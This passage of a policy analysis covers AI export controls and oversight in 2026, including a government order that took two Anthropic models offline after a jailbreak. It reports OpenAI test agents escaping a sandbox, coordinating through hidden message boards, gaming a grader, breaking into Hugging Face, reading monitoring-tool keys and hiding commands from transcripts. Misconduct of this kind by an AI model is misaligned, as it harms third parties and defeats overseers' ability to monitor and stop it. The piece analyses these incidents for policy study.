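Nvidia has objected with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill requires none of these. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the idea to the Clipper chip and warns that a mandatory security feature can introduce new weaknesses. The comparison is a little unfair, because Clipper gave the police access to people's conversations, while a location check need not reveal what a chip is computing. Chip companies' other complaint, that customers abroad will trust American products less, is harder to dismiss. Nvidia itself announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements.

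China has acted on that distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Chinese buyers who believe Washington can track Nvidia's chips have one more reason to buy from Huawei. Losing those sales would matter little to an American official who wants fewer Nvidia chips in China, but similar distrust would matter in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where the United States wants customers to buy its chips and let it check where they are.

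## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls from chips to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The department did this by letter and needed no inspectors abroad. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide within five hours of receiving the letter.

### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

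Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since April, the company had offered an earlier version only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. On 9 June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of these partners and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

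A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models worried him. Officials had asked for the feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's side quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended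 Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts conflict about what happened the next day, 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that the jailbreak was minor.

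At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA's red teams, which test defences by attacking them, also lost Mythos because they had been using it through Glasswing.

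### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible.

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes.

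On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that in over 99 per cent of cases blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company had also promised officials early access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests.

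Mythos 5 remained restricted. Although a licence was no longer needed, Anthropic was still working out with the government which other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have access to it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This was partly a return to the earlier arrangement, because Anthropic had also shown officials its list of partners before June.

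### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The letter also cited a rule on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities support the concern about military intelligence, but says the law firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

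The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore needed a licence, as did a customer in Delhi.

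It is much less clear that the user of an AI model receives any technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's authority plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
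| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Lutnick's letter took the broadest view of what counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on that view. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 on cloud software, and raises the same doubt that was later raised about the rule on renting chips abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules.

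The government will probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access can then give away some of the technology, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. The Harvard analysis compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code, so the analysis argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release. This seems right as a reading of the rules, though distillation may be a more serious leak in practice than reverse engineering.

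No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 act and other statutes allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Bernstein's case over encryption code also ended without a final ruling because the government changed its rules first.

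The government's threat is strong even if its legal argument is weak, because a lawsuit can take months or years and few companies could leave their best product offline for that long. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026).

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Officials had other reasons for the order besides Amazon's report. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak made a working cyber weapon available and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. White House officials said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed they had proof. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. Fox Business'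 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, and that they thought the company had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything.

Officials had also begun to worry about who was using Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut the company off when asked. Some reports named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls. Semafor's *White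 House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws as few, minor and already known. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all of them could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion. About 80 security experts signed an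 open letter asking officials to lift the order.

The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic. If Haiku 4.5 can do the same thing, taking Fable 5 offline barely hinders attackers. Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, as the office that assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government has published no tests that contradict it.

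The wider worry is harder to dismiss because Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Officials who doubted that the company would react quickly had some reason to want the model offline while experts checked Amazon's report. This concern would justify a suspension of a few days more easily than one of eighteen days.

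### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some people suspected a different motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed use for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

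In April an appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain risk label, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to the company's financial losses (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

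Her ruling concerns those earlier measures, and the June order came from a different department. The evidence about the motive for the June order is inconclusive. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and officials did not restrict rival models that could find the same flaws. But an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks.

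### Power without a procedure

Even with the best of motives, the order would have been open to criticism, because there was no agreed way to test Amazon's claim. Kessler said that a letter to a single company does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, were still asking for the technical evaluation and the criteria for lifting the order, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Liccardo's office. It was unclear what finally changed officials' minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

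Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It rates how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. An independent laboratory could have run the same comparison with weaker models in June, perhaps within a day or two, which would have given officials better evidence than the two companies' conflicting claims. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes a similar argument for a permanent review agency.

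*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. On 26 June, before such standards were in place, OpenAI agreed to officials' request to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it amounted to licensing, since no company would now risk defying the White House.

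### Why a letter was enough

Customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet and never held copies of the models, so Anthropic could cut everyone off by refusing their requests. The company is in San Francisco, where American prosecutors can reach its managers, and the other cloud services that offered Fable 5 (Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's) are American too. The government did not have to find any computers or ask another country for help. By contrast, the defenders against Conficker had to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help.

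R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect. A foreigner can disguise his location, and an American can pass on the model's answers. This is a good objection to the order as Lutnick wrote it, which shut out only foreigners. But the order worked because Anthropic went much further than the wording and shut out everyone, so it did not need to know who anyone was.

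That breadth also drew criticism abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". If such countries build their own models or turn to Chinese ones, a future order from Washington will affect fewer users.

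The order could not have worked if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June. People in many countries would have had copies by the 12th, and taking the file off Anthropic's website would not have stopped those copies from running. A better classifier would not have helped either, because anyone with the weights can run the model without one. The legal basis would also have been weaker, since the export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available.

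Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, is an open-weight model from China, so the US government can't order a company to switch it off. The security experts' open letter said Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. If that's right, shutting down a hosted American model might keep its abilities from attackers only until someone publishes an equally good one.

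It also helped that Fable 5 was only three days old, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before, which Anthropic left running. Legion, which had already built its product on Fable 5, was in court eleven days later.

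## OpenAI's escaped agents and the hack of Hugging Face

In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test that nobody outside the company could see. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own models were responsible. In June, by contrast, American officials learned of the weakness in Fable 5 because Anthropic had released the model and researchers at another company had tried it.

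Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers the whole episode. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on a single week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

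### From a note in May to a break-in in July

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments that are supposed to keep them away from other computers. The agents still needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal store called Artifactory.

On 12 May, an agent that could not find a data file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On 26 June they gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. The company also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and it resumed its hacking tests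 on 7 July.

The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

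A few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. That evening, one of them started a new message board by using folder names in the store as messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

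Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have earned full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's grader did not perform, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

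On 10 July an agent found login keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access in several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, and had downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

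Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think finding clues about the grader mattered more.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, where an AI model sorts alarms. The company locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was behind the attack. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, adds that Hugging Face had called the FBI before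 OpenAI alerted the company.

To investigate, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards of the leading commercial models blocked the work because the logs were full of attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government that restricted open-weight models would have to give defenders some other way to analyse attacks.

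OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing:

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that its report mentions |
| 27 June | An alarm led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and scanning the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
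| 5 July | Staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alarm went off about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the test after five and a half hours |

After the alarm on 19 July, which was not directly related to Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored on another company's service and found Hugging Face login keys. They warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software store. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

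By then, ten weeks had passed since the first note. The alarm went off on 19 July, when the agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days. They kept going, and over the next few hours they read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. One agent completed its ExploitGym task three minutes before staff began to stop the test.

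OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the importance of the message board when they approved the restart. Other staff had seen it in May and June, so the company had the information but the people making the decision did not. Reuters' sources add that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. (OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not say which.)

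OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI says this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But it is much easier to detect an attack in old records after you know what happened.

### What outsiders found in September

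In early September, volunteers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been leaving messages on a German wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites that agents had used. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, which agents had edited nearly 30 times between May and July. The researchers think these agents were separate from those in the July attack and had permission to use the web, so tighter sandboxes would not have prevented their activity.

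A more serious case involved the Australian government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending got into an Australian health services portal and opened some private files, although no individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government after another 30 days, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI has now notified dozens of organisations about its agents and expects its review to take months.

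### The limits on METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate, but it set the terms. They had to answer seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. They could study the records only in OpenAI's offices, for two days at first and eventually for six. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the researchers say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

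They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse them. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it often accepted the agents' own justifications. Cotra said the team learned about important matters, such as the complex way the agents had organised themselves, only on the last day.

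The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the agents' actions inside those systems probably matter more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was. He has a good case, since agents that obtain keys to a company's monitoring tools may be able to interfere with its ability to detect them.

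OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. They praised its staff for being open, and their report describes how the agents worked together in far more detail than OpenAI's does. But a company that can choose the questions, the dates and the length of the visit has a lot of influence over what an inquiry finds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have trade secrets. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

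### A warning or ordinary negligence

Khlaaf also objects to calling the models "rogue". She says they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, under a faulty reward system, and that few people understand how limited sandboxes are. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, responded to the news by accusing OpenAI of putting his life at risk. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes them both.

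There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was negligent. It gave agents impossible tasks, at first let them all use the same key to the software store, and restarted the tests two days after finding that somebody had taken over the store. It also knew that persistent models could cause trouble. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day OpenAI connected itself to the attack, describes how the company had earlier suspended internal use of a long-running model after failures its tests had not caught.

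The agents also had a narrow aim, to pass a test, and they tried to deceive the automatic grader much more than they tried to deceive people. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold in this test.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found tests of this trick in at least 96 transcripts.

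OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common during training, and OpenAI found the increase only when it looked back after the attack. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as of security.

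Better security would probably have kept these agents out of Hugging Face, so Khlaaf is right about the immediate cause. But other leading companies have made similar mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions cases at Anthropic and Meta, and Google has confirmed that its models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by 9 September. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

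Those models had some reason to think that the targets were fake. OpenAI's agents had less reason to think so, and they got out by finding previously unknown flaws in commercial software. One would also expect to see repeated negligence if companies were slowly losing control of their systems, because models keep getting better at exploiting mistakes that used to be harmless.

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, since they ran on its own chips. Many of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test had shut them down, and the attack quickly weakened. So these were not uncontrolled AI systems in the full sense, and OpenAI's report mentions no copying of the model's weights to other machines. But the company's ability to stop the agents was of little use while the people in charge did not know about the attack.

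### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. In August it paused some training for two weeks, its first training pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face hack. It had also decided that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "critical" hacking risk, which required a pause under its own policy.

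OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers. Competition may make it hard for one company to keep monitoring in this way, because a company that skipped it could do more research with the same chips.

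An incident soon tested the new rules. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alarm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

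OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

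The September case was a big improvement on July because detection took minutes instead of days, but stopping the agent had become the slow part. In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identity number, and the computers that run the models check with Control Room before producing any output for that job. When somebody cancels the number, the model stops within 35 seconds, even if the rest of the job keeps running. If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to the models.

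This is a sensible design, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system orders a stop. On 27 June the responders knew which test was causing the alarm and let it continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. OpenAI has published no independent measurements of how well the system works.

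### What a government would have needed to know

The best time for a government to act was before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Officials would have needed to know that agents had taken over the software store, that they had been leaving each other messages since May, and that OpenAI was about to restart the same kind of test with its safeguards off. Those facts were reason enough to ask OpenAI to show that its agents could no longer get out, even if officials did not foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

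OpenAI had no general duty to report any of this. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to the New York Times that reporting was voluntary, and he and other members of Congress now want to make it compulsory. The deadline would matter. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19.50 on 5 July. With a 24-hour deadline, a report would have reached officials before the restart. With a 72-hour deadline, which European law sets for personal data breaches, it could have arrived as late as 19.50 on 8 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for almost 20 hours, and officials would have had about 57 hours to stop the test before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

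On 5 July, OpenAI's leaders understood the problem as a flaw in a software store that engineers had fixed. Even a prompt report might not have helped if it had described the problem that way. A reporting rule would have to apply whenever agents get past a restriction, whether or not the company thinks it matters. Officials would also need enough technical skill to connect the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, which OpenAI's leaders had failed to do.

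The FBI had a later, smaller chance. It heard from Hugging Face when the attack was probably over, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI until 19 July. Only a handful of companies had models capable of such an attack. An official with their security teams' phone numbers could have asked each company to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have stopped its agents before they read the 956 passwords and keys.

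If OpenAI had refused, the government would have needed a legal power to stop a test inside a private company. The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June imposed an export control, and those rules probably would not let officials halt an internal test.

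## Permanent government supervision of AI developers

A nuclear regulator can send inspectors into a power station, read its records and order it to close. In 1987 the American regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No government supervises AI developers this closely. The European Union can demand information about a model and order it off the market, and China checks many AI services before the public can use them. The United States relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies, though two bills in Congress would change that.

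### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. These developers must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

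A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, and gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that do not sign can expect more questions from the Commission.

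The Commission's AI Office supervises all this. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, examine the model, with access to the source code and help from outside experts. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, to withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion.

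Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that these powers took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks fail. Enforcement of the EU's law on large online platforms also began gently. The Commission opened its first case within months but issued no fines in the first year.

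The EU AI Act has two gaps that matter for loss of control. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The AI Office would have had clearer authority over the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

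A recall would also remove a model from the European market only, so an American developer could comply and keep running the same model in Texas.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

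In China, an AI company first tests its own model against a national standard. It writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a random sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. The company sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the file to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. Inspectors can later ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

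This gives China a compulsory check before release, which Europe and the United States lack. But the check mainly covers what a chatbot tells people. The first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values". A model could answer every political question correctly and still be good at breaking into computers. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, and they govern services inside China, so they do not stop a company from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download.

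On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal tests, the new rules could close the largest gap. Chinese officials may not need to wait for the rules in an emergency, since they told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 without needing a new law.

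### The United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary review of AI models. The NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

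An earlier draft of the executive order was stricter, allowing 90 days of access when some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump postponed the signing in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Ten days after he signed the milder version, his officials forced Fable 5 offline with an export control. Companies now have good reason to volunteer, but the order gives officials no right to demand a document, enter a laboratory or stop a test.

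Some states require more documentation from AI developers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and creates an oversight office. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

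None of these laws lets a state official switch off a model. California's reporting rule counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would not meet that definition, because the agents responsible hurt nobody.

### Two bills in Congress

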